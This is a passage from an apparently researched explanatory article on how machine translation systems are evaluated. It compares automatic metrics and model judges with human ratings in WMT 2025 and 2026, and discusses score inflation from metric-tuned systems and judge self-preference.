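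### Reporting accuracy and fluency separately

MQM annotations already contain the information needed to score accuracy and fluency separately. Mistranslations, omissions, additions and untranslated text count as accuracy errors, while awkward style and mistakes in grammar, spelling or punctuation count as fluency errors. Adding up the penalties in each group gives two scores per system, which can be compared in a table or plot.

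Researchers divide errors between accuracy and fluency differently, so the scores should be reported with the list of categories. Lim and colleagues count terminology errors as accuracy errors, while *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* counts them as fluency errors for German and Chinese but puts "wrong term" under accuracy for Spanish. That paper also counts register errors as fluency errors, so a model that made a rude message polite might lose fluency points for a change in meaning. Refusals and added notes are best counted separately.

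Full MQM annotation is expensive, so Lim and colleagues suggest asking raters for one score for accuracy and another for fluency, as WMT did in 2016. Ideally, the raters judging fluency would see only the translation, so that its closeness to the source doesn't influence them.

If one system scores better on both accuracy and fluency, there is no need to combine the scores. If the scores disagree, the choice depends on the text. Accuracy usually matters more in a contract, while fluency may matter more in casual conversation. Shayegh and Kazemi suggest finding the right balance for a metric by writing a few pairs of translations, one slightly more accurate and the other slightly more fluent, and deciding which of each pair you would rather use. The same method would work for choosing a system.

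## How automatic rankings compare with human judgments

Every year, WMT's organizers collect human ratings of translation systems and also score the same systems automatically. Comparing the two sets of scores shows how often a commercial model with a low automatic score also gets a low rating from people.

### MQM and ESA

MQM annotators label each error with a severity (minor or major) and a category, such as mistranslation or grammar. The usual penalty is 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, though some categories have their own weights.

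ESA leaves out the categories. Annotators mark the errors first, then move a slider to score the whole passage from 0 to 100, so they have the errors in view when they choose the score. The 2025 instructions, which Kocmi and colleagues reprint, define a minor error as style, grammar or word choice that could be better or more natural. A major error changes the meaning significantly or makes the text very hard to understand.

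In this invented example, the source is *La reunión se aplazó hasta el jueves porque la directora estaba enferma*, and the reference is "The meeting was postponed until Thursday because the director was ill."

| Output | Errors | MQM penalty | Plausible ESA score | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They pushed the meeting back to Thursday because the director was ill. | None | 0 | 100 | 49 |
| The meeting was postponed for Thursday because the director was ill. | One minor ("for") | 1 | 85 | 73 |
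| The meeting was postponed until Tuesday because the director was ill. | One major ("Tuesday") | 5 | 40 | 73 |

BLEU gives the translation with the clumsy preposition and the one with the wrong day the same score, because each differs from the reference by one word in the middle of the sentence. The translation without errors scores lowest, but annotators have no reason to penalize it, since they compare it with the source rather than the reference. In 2025, annotators also rated the human references this way, treating them as the output of another system.

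Human scores still depend partly on style. Unnatural wording counts as a minor error, and a perfect ESA score requires both the meaning and the style to match the source. Unlike MQM scores, ESA scores can't be split into accuracy and fluency. In 2025, WMT used MQM for only two of its 16 human-evaluated language pairs.

### From annotations to a ranking

A system's human score is the average over its passages. The organizers use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to decide whether two systems really differ. The test takes the difference between the two systems' scores on each passage, ranks these differences by size, and checks whether the large ones mostly favor the same system. If two equally good systems would produce a result this lopsided less than 5% of the time, the organizers treat the difference as real.

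Each system then gets a range of ranks, which extends up and down the list until the next system is significantly different. In 2025, for example, the top four English-to-Italian systems averaged 79.4, 79.4, 79.0 and 78.7. All four have the range 1–4, so their order is not meaningful. The next system averaged 75.5 and has the range 5–7. A cluster is a group of systems whose ranges don't overlap with those of any system outside it.

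The ratings are noisier than these ranks suggest. Each system had about 400 annotated passages per language pair. On passages that every annotator rated, the correlation between annotators was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.28 for Japanese and 0.23 for Chinese. The paper lists a single annotator each for Czech to German and English to Czech. The 19 systems also form 171 pairs to test, so a few of the significant differences are probably due to chance.

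The choice of passages also affects the comparison. To avoid paying people to rate near-identical translations, the organizers kept only the half of the test set on which the systems' outputs differed most, as measured by chrF. The systems' wording therefore differs more in the human evaluation than in the full test set.

### Results before 2025

Early comparisons suggested that metrics underrated language models. *How Good Are GPT Models at Machine Translation?* (Hendy, Abdelrehim and colleagues, 2023) found that lexical metrics underrated the GPT models' translations considerably, while human ratings agreed with CometKiwi. In *Large Language Models "Ad Referendum"* (Briva-Iglesias, Camargo and Dogru, 2024), which compared systems on legal texts, automatic metrics favored Google Translate, but translators rated it and GPT-4 about equally.

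Both results fit the idea that metrics penalize a language model's wording. In the 2024 WMT competition, people rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet best or joint best in nine of 11 language pairs, but the metrics had favored Unbabel's Tower 70B. Because Tower was optimized for COMET, the metrics may have overrated it rather than underrated Claude.

If the metric penalizes a model's style, the model will score too low against every rival that writes more like the reference. If the metric instead overrates one rival, the model's own score may be fair, and only the comparison with that rival is misleading.

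### The 2025 competition

The 2025 automatic ranking, AutoRank, combined five scores for most language pairs. XCOMET-XL and a version of MetricX compared the output with a reference when there was one, while CometKiwi-XL used only the source. The other two scores came from GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, which judged the output without a reference. The organizers put the five scores on a common scale, averaged them, and rescaled the averages so that the best system got 1 and the worst got the total number of systems. An AutoRank of 4 therefore doesn't mean fourth place, and because very bad systems widen the range, most good systems fall between about 1 and 10.

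Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter translation model from the Chinese company Tencent, came first in this ranking for every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. The table shows human scores for translation from English, with AutoRank in brackets.

| Into | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 79.9 (1.0) | 85.8 (2.5) | 83.7 (2.9) | 79.3 (5.8) | 89.2 |
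| Icelandic | 63.2 (1.0) | 77.6 (1.8) | 68.0 (1.9) | 47.8 (5.2) | 87.5 |
| Estonian | 70.3 (1.0) | 78.8 (2.5) | 72.2 (3.0) | 53.0 (6.5) | 83.1 |
| Russian | 80.2 (1.0) | 83.4 (4.4) | 76.2 (5.4) | 75.9 (8.7) | 70.5 |
| Chinese | 88.2 (1.0) | 83.8 (4.0) | 84.0 (4.7) | 86.9 (7.2) | 82.1 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 (1.0) | 60.6 (5.8) | 77.0 (6.7) | 55.7 (7.8) | 78.5 |

People rated Gemini 2.5 Pro the best machine system, or joint best, in 14 of the 16 pairs. The exceptions were Chinese and Egyptian Arabic. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked much lower with people than with the metrics in Japanese, where it fell to a tie for eighth, and in Icelandic. It still came second in Russian and Czech, tied for first in Italian and Korean, and beat many far larger models.

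Some commercial models gained more than others when systems were ranked by human ratings instead of automatic metrics. This comparison covers the pairs in which AutoRank placed Shy-hunyuan-MT ahead and people rated both systems.

| Commercial model | Pairs compared | Model had the higher human average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 | 8 |
| Claude 4 | 15 | 4 |

Some of these differences are too small to be significant, but the automatic ranking was usually wrong about Gemini, right about half the time for GPT-4.1, and usually right about Claude. A general rule such as "metrics underrate commercial models" would have been wrong about Claude in most languages.

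Surprisingly, the human references reached the top cluster in only six of the 15 language pairs that had one. In Russian, people rated Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude above the reference, which tied for roughly tenth place, so a model that moves away from that reference may well be improving. In Icelandic, the reference beat Gemini by 10 points and Claude by 40, so a difference from the reference is much more likely to be a mistake. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the annotators' taste in style or vocabulary could explain some of the references' low ranks.

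### How a metric can inflate a rival's score

Tencent trained Shy-hunyuan-MT with reinforcement learning, partly optimizing it for metrics similar to those in AutoRank. The reward used two automatic scores: XCOMET-XXL, a larger version of AutoRank's XCOMET-XL, and GEMBA with DeepSeek V3 as the judge. AutoRank also uses GEMBA.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this problem metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*. It arises when developers use the same metric, or a related one, both to build a system and to evaluate it. The paper covers two common cases: filtering training data with a metric and using one to choose among candidate translations. Evaluating with a different metric doesn't reliably solve the problem, because related metrics make similar mistakes.

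Choosing the translation that scores highest on a metric can raise the score without any improvement that a human reader would notice. Suppose a system writes 20 equally good translations of a passage, and the metric's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest-scoring translation will be about 3.7 points above the mean, even though it is no better than the other 19. If a second metric's errors have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5 with those of the first, the chosen translation will also score about 1.9 points too high on the second metric, on average.

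Real candidates do differ in quality, so choosing among them usually brings some real gain along with the false one. The most popular method in 2025, which 11 teams reported using, was minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y\in C}\;\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y'\in C}u(y,y')$$

Here $C$ is the set of candidates and $u$ is a metric, such as MetricX, that scores candidate $y$ as if candidate $y'$ were the reference. The system outputs the candidate that agrees best with all the others according to that metric. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, but the model learns to write translations that the metric scores highly and no longer needs to generate many candidates.

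The organizers collected the commercial models' translations with a plain prompt and didn't choose among candidates. We don't know whether the companies used any of these metrics in training.

### Evidence that tuning inflated the rivals' scores

Cohere built its competition entry, CommandA-WMT, from Command A by tuning it with DPO and using MBR with MetricX to choose among up to 20 candidates. The organizers also tested the ordinary Command A, which allows something close to a before-and-after comparison.

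| Language pair | AutoRank: Command A | AutoRank: CommandA-WMT | Human: Command A | Human: CommandA-WMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English to Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| English to Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| Czech to German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

The specialized version of Cohere's Command A was better in Czech and Ukrainian. In German, its AutoRank improved, but people rated it significantly lower. In Italian, it overtook Gemini and GPT-4.1 on AutoRank (2.6 against 4.4 and 4.5, where lower is better), but people placed both in a higher cluster. Much of the change in the automatic ranking came from what Cohere had done to its own system, though someone looking only at that ranking might have blamed the commercial models' style. Command A is also a commercial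 model, and here preference tuning improved its automatic rank.

The second entry, Laniqo's, started from EuroLLM-9B, an open model. The team tuned it with CPO and used quality metrics to help choose its output. In Italian, AutoRank improved from 15.2 for EuroLLM-9B to 7.6 for Laniqo's system, but the human score fell from 56.6 to 53.4. EuroLLM-9B may have done even better with its own prompt format, which the organizers didn't use.

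The individual metrics show where the extra points came from. These English-to-Czech metric scores are from Kocmi and colleagues' preliminary ranking, and the human scores are from the final results.

| System | XCOMET-XL (reference) | MetricX error (reference) | CometKiwi-XL (no reference) | GPT-4.1 as judge | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.574 | 6.2 | 0.633 | 91.5 | 88.7 |
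| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.639 | 5.5 | 0.658 | 89.4 | 87.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.576 | 6.6 | 0.630 | 89.7 | 80.8 |
| Claude 4 | 0.522 | 7.9 | 0.606 | 83.0 | 79.6 |
| Laniqo | 0.608 | 6.5 | 0.643 | 69.9 | 66.1 |

Laniqo's system has the second-highest XCOMET-XL score in this language pair, yet human annotators rated it more than 13 points below Claude. It also scores higher than Claude and even Gemini on CometKiwi-XL. Closeness to the reference can't explain that result, because CometKiwi-XL doesn't use the reference. GPT-4.1's ratings of Laniqo agreed much more closely with the annotators' ratings, though systems can also be tuned to score well with a model judge.

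Shy-hunyuan-MT also leads on MetricX and CometKiwi-XL, neither of which was part of its reward. Metric interference would produce this result, because all these neural metrics were trained on similar human ratings. But the lead could also arise because the metrics all penalize something in Gemini's translations, and this comparison alone can't show which explanation is right.

Inflation is the better supported explanation for the large reversals in 2025. The reversals occur in systems whose developers used metrics to train them or choose their output, and in the comparisons with Command A and EuroLLM-9B, the automatic rank changes much more than the human one. Kocmi and colleagues also suggest that Shy-hunyuan-MT's reward is a likely reason for its fall, and they point to similar shifts among other systems that used metrics.

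### What inflation does not explain

Claude 4 and GPT-4.1 are a useful comparison because the organizers prompted both in the same way and did not rerank either model's translations. GPT-4.1 had the better AutoRank in 14 of the 15 language pairs in which people rated both. People also clearly preferred GPT-4.1 in eight of these 14. In the other six, which include Russian, Czech and Korean, the two models' ranges of human ranks overlap, and Claude's average human score was almost 3 points higher in Chinese.

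In those six pairs, something lowered Claude's automatic scores but had little effect on the annotators' ratings. Style is an obvious candidate. But in Czech, Claude scored below GPT-4.1 on all five components of AutoRank, three of which don't use a reference, so distance from the reference can't be the whole reason. These metrics may all score certain wording higher, regardless of the reference.

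The judges could also have distorted this comparison, because GPT-4.1 rated its own translations. However, the other judge, Command A, also scored GPT-4.1 higher than Claude in Czech. GPT-4.1 and Claude have both had preference tuning, so comparing them can't show what tuning does in general.

The best test of a purely lexical metric is translation from English to Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal. The organizers didn't trust neural metrics for Bhojpuri, so AutoRank used only chrF++.

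| System | chrF++ | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.6 | 94.9 |
| ONLINE-B (an anonymized online translation service) | 37.1 | 67.2 |
| Claude 4 | 36.7 | 83.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.6 | 82.8 |
| NLLB (dedicated system) | 34.3 | 75.6 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 28.8 | 1.7 |

ONLINE-B scored slightly above Claude and GPT-4.1 on chrF++, but people rated it about 16 points lower than either. The usual explanation predicts this kind of reversal, and the ranking used no neural metrics. But Gemini was clearly first on chrF++ and also first in the human ratings. Whatever its tuning did to its style, Gemini still matched the reference more closely than any other system.

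English to Maasai, the other pair ranked by chrF++ alone, doesn't allow a useful comparison between automatic rankings and human judgments, because even the human reference scored below 10 out of 100 and the annotators' ratings barely correlated with each other.

A second annotation of Serbian translations also counts against the idea that commercial models lose points because they write more naturally. A researcher with translation experience re-annotated nine translations of 40 documents, marking both errors and "rewards", passages that depart from the source's wording but keep its full meaning and sound completely natural.

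| Translation into Serbian | Words in errors | Words in rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Human reference | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| GemTrans (Google) | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Claude 4 | 15.2% | 0.3% |

Shy-hunyuan-MT, which led the automatic ranking, had several times as many idiomatic passages as GPT-4.1 or Claude. If free, natural wording were the reason for the commercial models' lower scores, Shy-hunyuan-MT should have lost points too. The counts come from one person's judgment of a small sample, but they are the only part of the evaluation that recorded good style directly.

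Google trained GemTrans from Gemma 3 using translation metrics as rewards, and found that changing the mix of rewards made its translations more literal or more creative. It submitted the more creative version as its main entry, expecting people to prefer it despite a risk to accuracy. That version tied for first place in Italian but had a human score of only 62.5 in Russian, well below GPT-4.1 and Claude.

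The 2025 data may also understate how often metrics penalize good systems. The organizers used AutoRank to decide which systems people would rate. They took the eight highest-ranked systems from the track for small open models, then added the highest-ranked remaining systems until they had about 18. A good system whose style scored badly on all the metrics could have been excluded before any annotator saw its translations.

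### Low scores that people confirmed

In Icelandic and Estonian, Claude 4 ranked well below Gemini and GPT-4.1 on AutoRank, and human evaluators agreed. They gave it 47.8 and 53.0 respectively, which is 26 to 30 points below Gemini and about midway between "flawed" and "good" on the ESA scale. A reader who attributed the poor automatic result to style and chose Claude 4 would have picked a much worse system for these languages.

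Shy-hunyuan-MT's low chrF++ score in Bhojpuri also matched human judgments, as people gave its translations 1.7 out of 100. The system ranked first in every other automatic ranking, so doing well in 15 language pairs didn't guarantee usable translations in another.

In Egyptian Arabic, by contrast, high automatic scores hid a failure. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, instead of the Egyptian dialect the task required, and annotators gave output in the wrong language a zero. This is probably also why CommandA-WMT scored 34.6 when Command A scored 74.0. Gemini scored between 80 and 89 on stories, social media posts and speech but 0.9 on news, which suggests that it used the formal variety for news.

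In this language pair, human raters gave GPT-4.1 a score of 77.0, the closest of any system to the human reference (78.5), and gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 3.2. Both model judges also scored GPT-4.1 higher. XCOMET-XL, however, gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 0.388 and GPT-4.1 only 0.265, even though it had the human reference for comparison. One plausible reason is that the metric was trained on far more formal Arabic than Egyptian. A commercial model can therefore lose points for following instructions that its rivals don't follow.

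Human ratings can go wrong in similar ways. Some annotators of the Serbian translations marked every word as an error because the text was in Latin script instead of Cyrillic, and their scores for such passages ranged from 10 to 90. Annotators also left some nonexistent words unmarked. In the second annotation of the same 40 documents, Claude's average fell from 85.9 in the official evaluation to 63.2, while Gemini's hardly changed. One human score is better evidence than one metric score, but it is still worth reading some of the translations when a result is surprising.

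### Contrastive evaluation in 2026

WMT changed its human evaluation for 2026, partly to remove these weaknesses. In *WMT26 General MT shared task*, Kocmi (2026) announced that people would rate all submitted systems, with no preselection by automatic metrics. Rating every system in full would cost too much, so the organizers planned to use dynamic sampling, which adjusts what material is selected during the evaluation. They reserved the right to exclude obviously broken systems.

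The new protocol is a contrastive form of ESA. Annotators see different systems' translations of the same passage together, rather than one at a time, then mark the errors in each and score them. This should reduce the effect of disagreements between annotators, since a strict annotator will be equally strict with every translation on the screen. Annotators should also notice more easily when one translation drops a detail that another keeps. But small differences in style may become more noticeable too, which could lead annotators to score by personal preference.

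*WMT26*, Machine Translate's guide to the conference in Budapest, lists the findings under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". The new evaluation is likely to be more reliable for commercial models but narrower, because WMT planned to concentrate on open models and test fewer proprietary ones in all but a few language pairs. It also planned to instruct systems on formality, terminology and expressive spelling, which will make it easier to tell whether the user asked for a style or the model adopted it by default.

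## Whether reference-free metrics and model judges avoid the problem

Reference-free metrics can't penalize a good translation for departing from a reference's wording, but they have other biases. In the 2025 rankings, for example, CometKiwi-XL put Laniqo's Czech translations above Gemini's, although people rated Laniqo's far lower.

### How CometKiwi and GEMBA-MQM score a translation

Lavie and colleagues tested versions of COMET-22 and CometKiwi trained on the same human ratings. COMET-22 turns each text into a separate vector, while CometKiwi processes the source and the output together in one network. CometKiwi has no reference, so it has to compare meanings across two languages, which is harder, especially if one of them was rare in its training data. It can also rely on properties of the output alone, such as fluency, if those were associated with high ratings in training.

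GEMBA-MQM is a prompt for a general language model, so it needs no training on ratings. According to *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), the model gets short instructions based on the MQM protocol and a few annotated examples, then lists the errors it finds. A formula turns the list into a score. Lavie and colleagues give the example of translating *Non parliamo italiano* ("We don't speak Italian") as "I don't speak Spanish!" If the model lists "I" and "Spanish" as major errors and the exclamation mark as a minor one, the penalty is 5 + 5 + 1 = 11. "Italian isn't a language we speak" should get no penalty, though it would score poorly on BLEU against the usual wording.

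Other judges give a score without listing errors. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, prompted GPT-5.4 this way and entered the resulting metric in WMT's 2026 metrics task. While developing it, they discarded prompts that did no better than CometKiwi and XCOMET-XL.

Scores from a prompted judge can depend heavily on the prompt. *TQLite* (2026) rewrote the GEMBA-MQM prompt to remove ambiguities, and the new version's scores agreed slightly less well with human ratings. *MITRA-Swarm* (2026), which describes a system for translating classical texts, added three examples to its judge's prompt, and the new scores had a correlation of only 0.47 with the old ones. For 96.4% of items, the judge also reported a score that didn't match the errors it had listed, so it is safer to have a program calculate the score from the list.

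### How WMT tested the metrics in 2025

Lavie and colleagues compared 48 metrics and judges with the human ratings from WMT's 2025 competition. They measured how well each picked the better of two systems and ranked different translations of the same segment, usually a paragraph.

For systems, they used soft pairwise accuracy (SPA). A statistical test gives a value $p_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 for each pair of systems. It is close to 0 if system $i$ is clearly better, close to 1 if system $j$ is, and about 0.5 if there is nothing to choose between them. SPA compares the values from human ratings with those from the metric, over the set $P$ of all pairs:

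$$\mathrm{SPA}=1-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\big|p_{ij}^{\text{human}}-p_{ij}^{\text{metric}}\big|$$

If people give 0.01 and the metric gives 0.03, that pair contributes 0.98. If the metric instead gives 0.97, clearly favoring the wrong system, the pair contributes 0.04.

For segments, the organizers counted how often each metric and the annotators agreed on which of two translations was better or that the two were tied. Most metrics almost never give two translations the same score, so the organizers chose a threshold for each metric and treated score differences below it as ties.

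These are averages over the 14 language pairs with references.

| Metric or judge | Uses the reference? | Systems (SPA) | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref (OpenAI's o3) | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER-No-Ref (o3) | No | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| Claude 4 | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | Yes | 0.770 | 0.553 |
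| BLEU | Yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel that sees only the output | No | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel that sees only the source | No | 0.509 | 0.193 |

Model judges were the best at picking the better system. For individual segments, however, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, which all compare the output with the reference, filled the top three rank clusters. YiSi-1 works much like BERTScore but gives rarer words more weight.

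The sentinels are metrics designed to lack information needed to judge translations properly, so their scores serve as a baseline. The source-only sentinel gives every translation of a segment the same score, so it is right only when the annotators also scored the translations equally, which happened 19.3% of the time. Guessing an order at random would be right about 40% of the time. Even YiSi-1's score of 0.558 is therefore weak evidence about any single segment.

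CometKiwi was barely better than the source-only sentinel at picking systems, and it did worse on both tests than the sentinel that doesn't use the source. Anyone who replaced BLEU with CometKiwi to avoid the influence of the reference's style would have agreed with the human ratings much less often.

The judges may do poorly on segments partly because they give many translations the same round score. The threshold can turn small differences into ties, but it can't separate two translations that a judge scored equally. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.176 on segments, slightly less than a metric would get by calling every pair a tie, yet its SPA was a respectable 0.730. Averaging over hundreds of segments can reveal differences that are lost in the round score for a single segment.

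### Why this counts against discarding references

The cleanest evidence comes from metrics that teams entered both with and without the reference. Adding the reference raised o3's agreement on segments from 0.499 to 0.549 and its SPA from 0.833 to 0.846. It raised MetricX-25's agreement on segments from 0.524 to 0.539 and its SPA from 0.681 to 0.727. TASER-Ref also had the best average over the two tests.

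A reference doesn't always help a model judge. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* tested Gemini 3 Flash as a judge with and without a reference and found small, inconsistent differences in its agreement with people, always below 0.07. The references may have helped less because they were rather formal, while the translations followed instructions about audience and purpose.

chrF's success is more surprising because people rated only the segments where the systems' outputs differed most, as measured by chrF. If differences in wording made reference-based metrics useless, chrF should have failed on these segments. However, the selection may also have favored garbled output, which is easy to score low with chrF because it shares few characters with any reference.

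Lavie and colleagues don't fully explain the result, which differs from those of recent years. They point out that the source texts were harder, the segments were longer and fewer, and the range of languages was wider. Replacing SPA with a simpler count of correctly ordered pairs hardly changed the results. They then removed the systems most likely to have been tuned on metrics and recalculated SPA.

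| Metric or judge | All systems | Without metric-tuned systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25-QE (no reference) | 0.681 | 0.747 |
| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.551 |

COMET-22 and MetricX recovered much of their agreement with people, as you'd expect if metric interference had been misleading them. CometKiwi recovered little.

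The remaining systems were mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services. BLEU scores agreed with the human ratings as well as before, and about as well as COMET-22 scores did, even though this is the kind of comparison in which people suspect BLEU of penalizing style. The average includes many pairs in which one system was obviously better, so BLEU can still be wrong about a particular model. But these results give little support to the claim that BLEU has stopped working for language models in general.

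Reference-based metrics need good references. SPA for chrF, BLEU and BERTScore was about 0.15 lower on language pairs whose human references people had rated poorly than on pairs with excellent references. For COMET-22, it was 0.04 lower. But some judges that never saw a reference did better on the pairs with poor references, Llama 3.1 8B by 0.20, so the two groups of language pairs must also differ in other ways.

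The organizers also estimated how far apart two systems' scores must be for 80% confidence that human ratings would favor the same system by a statistically significant margin. The gap had to be 3.0 points on BLEU, 2.8 on chrF, 1.7 on COMET-22 (on its 100-point scale) and 6.1 on GPT-4.1's ratings. A BLEU gap of only 0.87 was usually enough for statistical significance on BLEU itself. These figures pool 14 language pairs, and the organizers warn against using them in place of a significance test or human evaluation.

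WMT26, the 2026 competition, planned to run newer judges, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, alongside chrF and YiSi-1. It will be a harder test for lexical metrics because its references are post-edited or automatically generated. For that reason alone, chrF could do worse than in 2025.

### Fluent text that fails the task

WMT also invites research teams to build challenge sets, which test metrics on specific weaknesses. One of the 2025 sets, CoDrift, has 3,326 translations that start faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. An invented example is a correct translation of "The shop closes at six" followed by a sentence about local taxes. According to Lavie and colleagues, CometKiwi and MetricX often gave such translations high scores. A reference-free metric may therefore miss notes that a chat model adds, which a comparison with the reference would catch.

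GAMBIT+ contains pairs of translations that differ only in the gender of a person whose gender the source doesn't specify. A fair metric should score both almost equally. Every metric tested showed a significant difference, ranging from under 4% to over 100% on a normalized scale, and most gave the masculine version a higher score overall. Removing the reference therefore doesn't stop a metric from favoring one of two equally valid wordings.

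A third set, SSA-MTE, covers 11 language pairs involving African languages. Most metrics correlated with human ratings of accuracy at below 0.4, and chrF did about as well as MetricX-25, the strongest trained metric entered.

*FiRE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a possible case of CometKiwi overrating a real system. DeepSeek-R1 compared translations into Chinese from six systems, judging accuracy, fluency and style separately. ALMA-13B-R ranked near the top on CometKiwi but second to last on accuracy. Its developers had used KIWI-XXL, a larger version of CometKiwi, to help choose its training pairs, so its high CometKiwi score is unsurprising. But the accuracy ranking comes from another model, so it is weaker evidence than human ratings.

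Model judges can also miss failures that are obvious to people. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, estimate that about 60% of the translations from WMT's 2025 competition that were supposed to be in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. The four models in the study gave these translations high scores, although the models and the human annotators had both been instructed to score them zero.

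Lavie and colleagues found similar results when they used F1 to measure how well each judge could flag translations that people had scored below 10. For Egyptian Arabic, a second human annotator reached 98%, GPT-4.1 84% and Claude 4 77%. The source-only sentinel, which can't distinguish between translations of the same source, reached 76%, so Claude 4 did hardly better than if it had flagged every translation.

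### Literal machine output and professional translators

*How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2025) tested whether judges recognize good literary translation. The study collected published human translations of 188 paragraphs from English and German books into English, German or Chinese, and had nine systems translate the same paragraphs. The table shows how often each kind of evaluation scored the human translation above those from the strongest systems: GPT-4o, Google Translate, DeepL and, for Chinese, Qwen 2.

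| Evaluator and method | Human translation preferred |
|---|---|
| Professional translators, rating from 0 to 6 | 94.4% |
| Students, choosing the best and the worst | 82.1% |
| Students, marking errors with MQM | 42.7% |
| XCOMET-XXL, without a reference | 21.3% |
| GEMBA-MQM, with a prompt adapted to literature | 9.6% |
| GEMBA-MQM, original prompt | 5.4% |

The 5.4% counts only the cases where GEMBA-MQM preferred the human translation, so the rest may include ties as well as preferences for a machine translation. GEMBA-MQM couldn't separate two translations if it found no errors in either. The students had the same trouble when they marked errors, but they did much better when they compared the translations directly.

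GEMBA-MQM's average scores also put GPT-4o and Google Translate above the human translators, so ties don't fully explain the result. The human translations were the least literal, and their sentence structure was less like the source's (0.21 on the paper's similarity measure, against 0.27 for DeepL). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge gives higher scores to literal translations. Its scores also tracked human judgments of accuracy much better than judgments of fluency or style. A professional translator may deliberately leave out a phrase or shift its meaning slightly for effect, and a judge that looks for errors is likely to mark the change as a mistake.

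This is a serious problem for anyone using a judge to show that a commercial model's free wording is an improvement, because the judge may penalize free wording just as comparison with a literal reference does. The study's judge was GPT-4o mini, an old model now, and the professionals rated only a small sample. Still, GEMBA-MQM agreed with the students' MQM scores better than any other metric in the study did, so good overall agreement with error annotations did not prevent the problem.

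### Judges that favor related models

The judge in that study came from the same company as GPT-4o, which it ranked first. Researchers call a judge's tendency to overrate its own output self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favor models that behave like them, and that self-preference is linked to how predictable the text is to the judge. Judges are usually preference-tuned commercial models themselves, so if this holds for translation, they could overrate such models in general, whereas people suspect BLEU of underrating them.

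A model judge's bias toward its own output is hard to measure, since the judge may rate that output highly because it is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a trusted judgment of each response from the judge's score and counts only the excess as bias.

*M-GATE* used three judges, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, to rate texts that models had translated into another language and back. It compared each judge's score with the other two judges' scores for the same response. The judges favored models from their own company by only 0.034 on the harder part of the test, and most of this came from the Google judge. They showed no greater bias toward output from the very same model. But this method can't detect a bias that all three judges share, such as a preference for phrases typical of language models, and a shared bias matters most when a commercial model competes with a dedicated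 translation system.

*MITRA-Swarm* found larger differences. It used one judge for routing inside the translation system and a separate judge to report results. The internal judge's scores were higher in all 12 versions of the system, by 1.9 to 6.8 MQM points. The internal judge may be more lenient, which would explain a constant gap, but a gap that varies by almost 5 points can change which version appears best.

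*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* suggests that models recognize their own phrasing and score it higher. This self-preference may be stronger in languages with little training data, where each model's phrasing is most distinctive.

A translation's probability under a language model is a poor measure of quality on its own. In WMT's 2025 evaluation, the entry UvA-MT scored each translation by how likely a calibrated version of Google's Gemma 3 12B was to produce it. UvA-MT's SPA was 0.466, lower than that of the sentinel metric that uses only the source text. The team had also entered the same model as a translator, so some of the translations it scored were its own.

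A judge can also miss an error for the same reason that the translator made it. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the feminine Czech word for "nurse". A judge that misses the clue in "men's" will accept this. The benchmark therefore supplies a rule for each of its 3,456 examples, such as not to accept the feminine word here, and the judge only has to check whether the translation follows it. A system can word the rest in any way, but the rules cover only the known difficulty in each example and don't measure overall quality.

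### How close judges come to human annotators

People often disagree about errors in a translation, which limits how well anyone can show that a judge works. Almaghout and colleagues measured this disagreement on WMT's 2023 data for English to German and Chinese to English, using three rounds of human annotation. The table gives F1 for agreement on error spans, where any overlap counts as a match.

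| Type of error | Between people | Between four models and people |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| Major | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 |
| Minor | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 |
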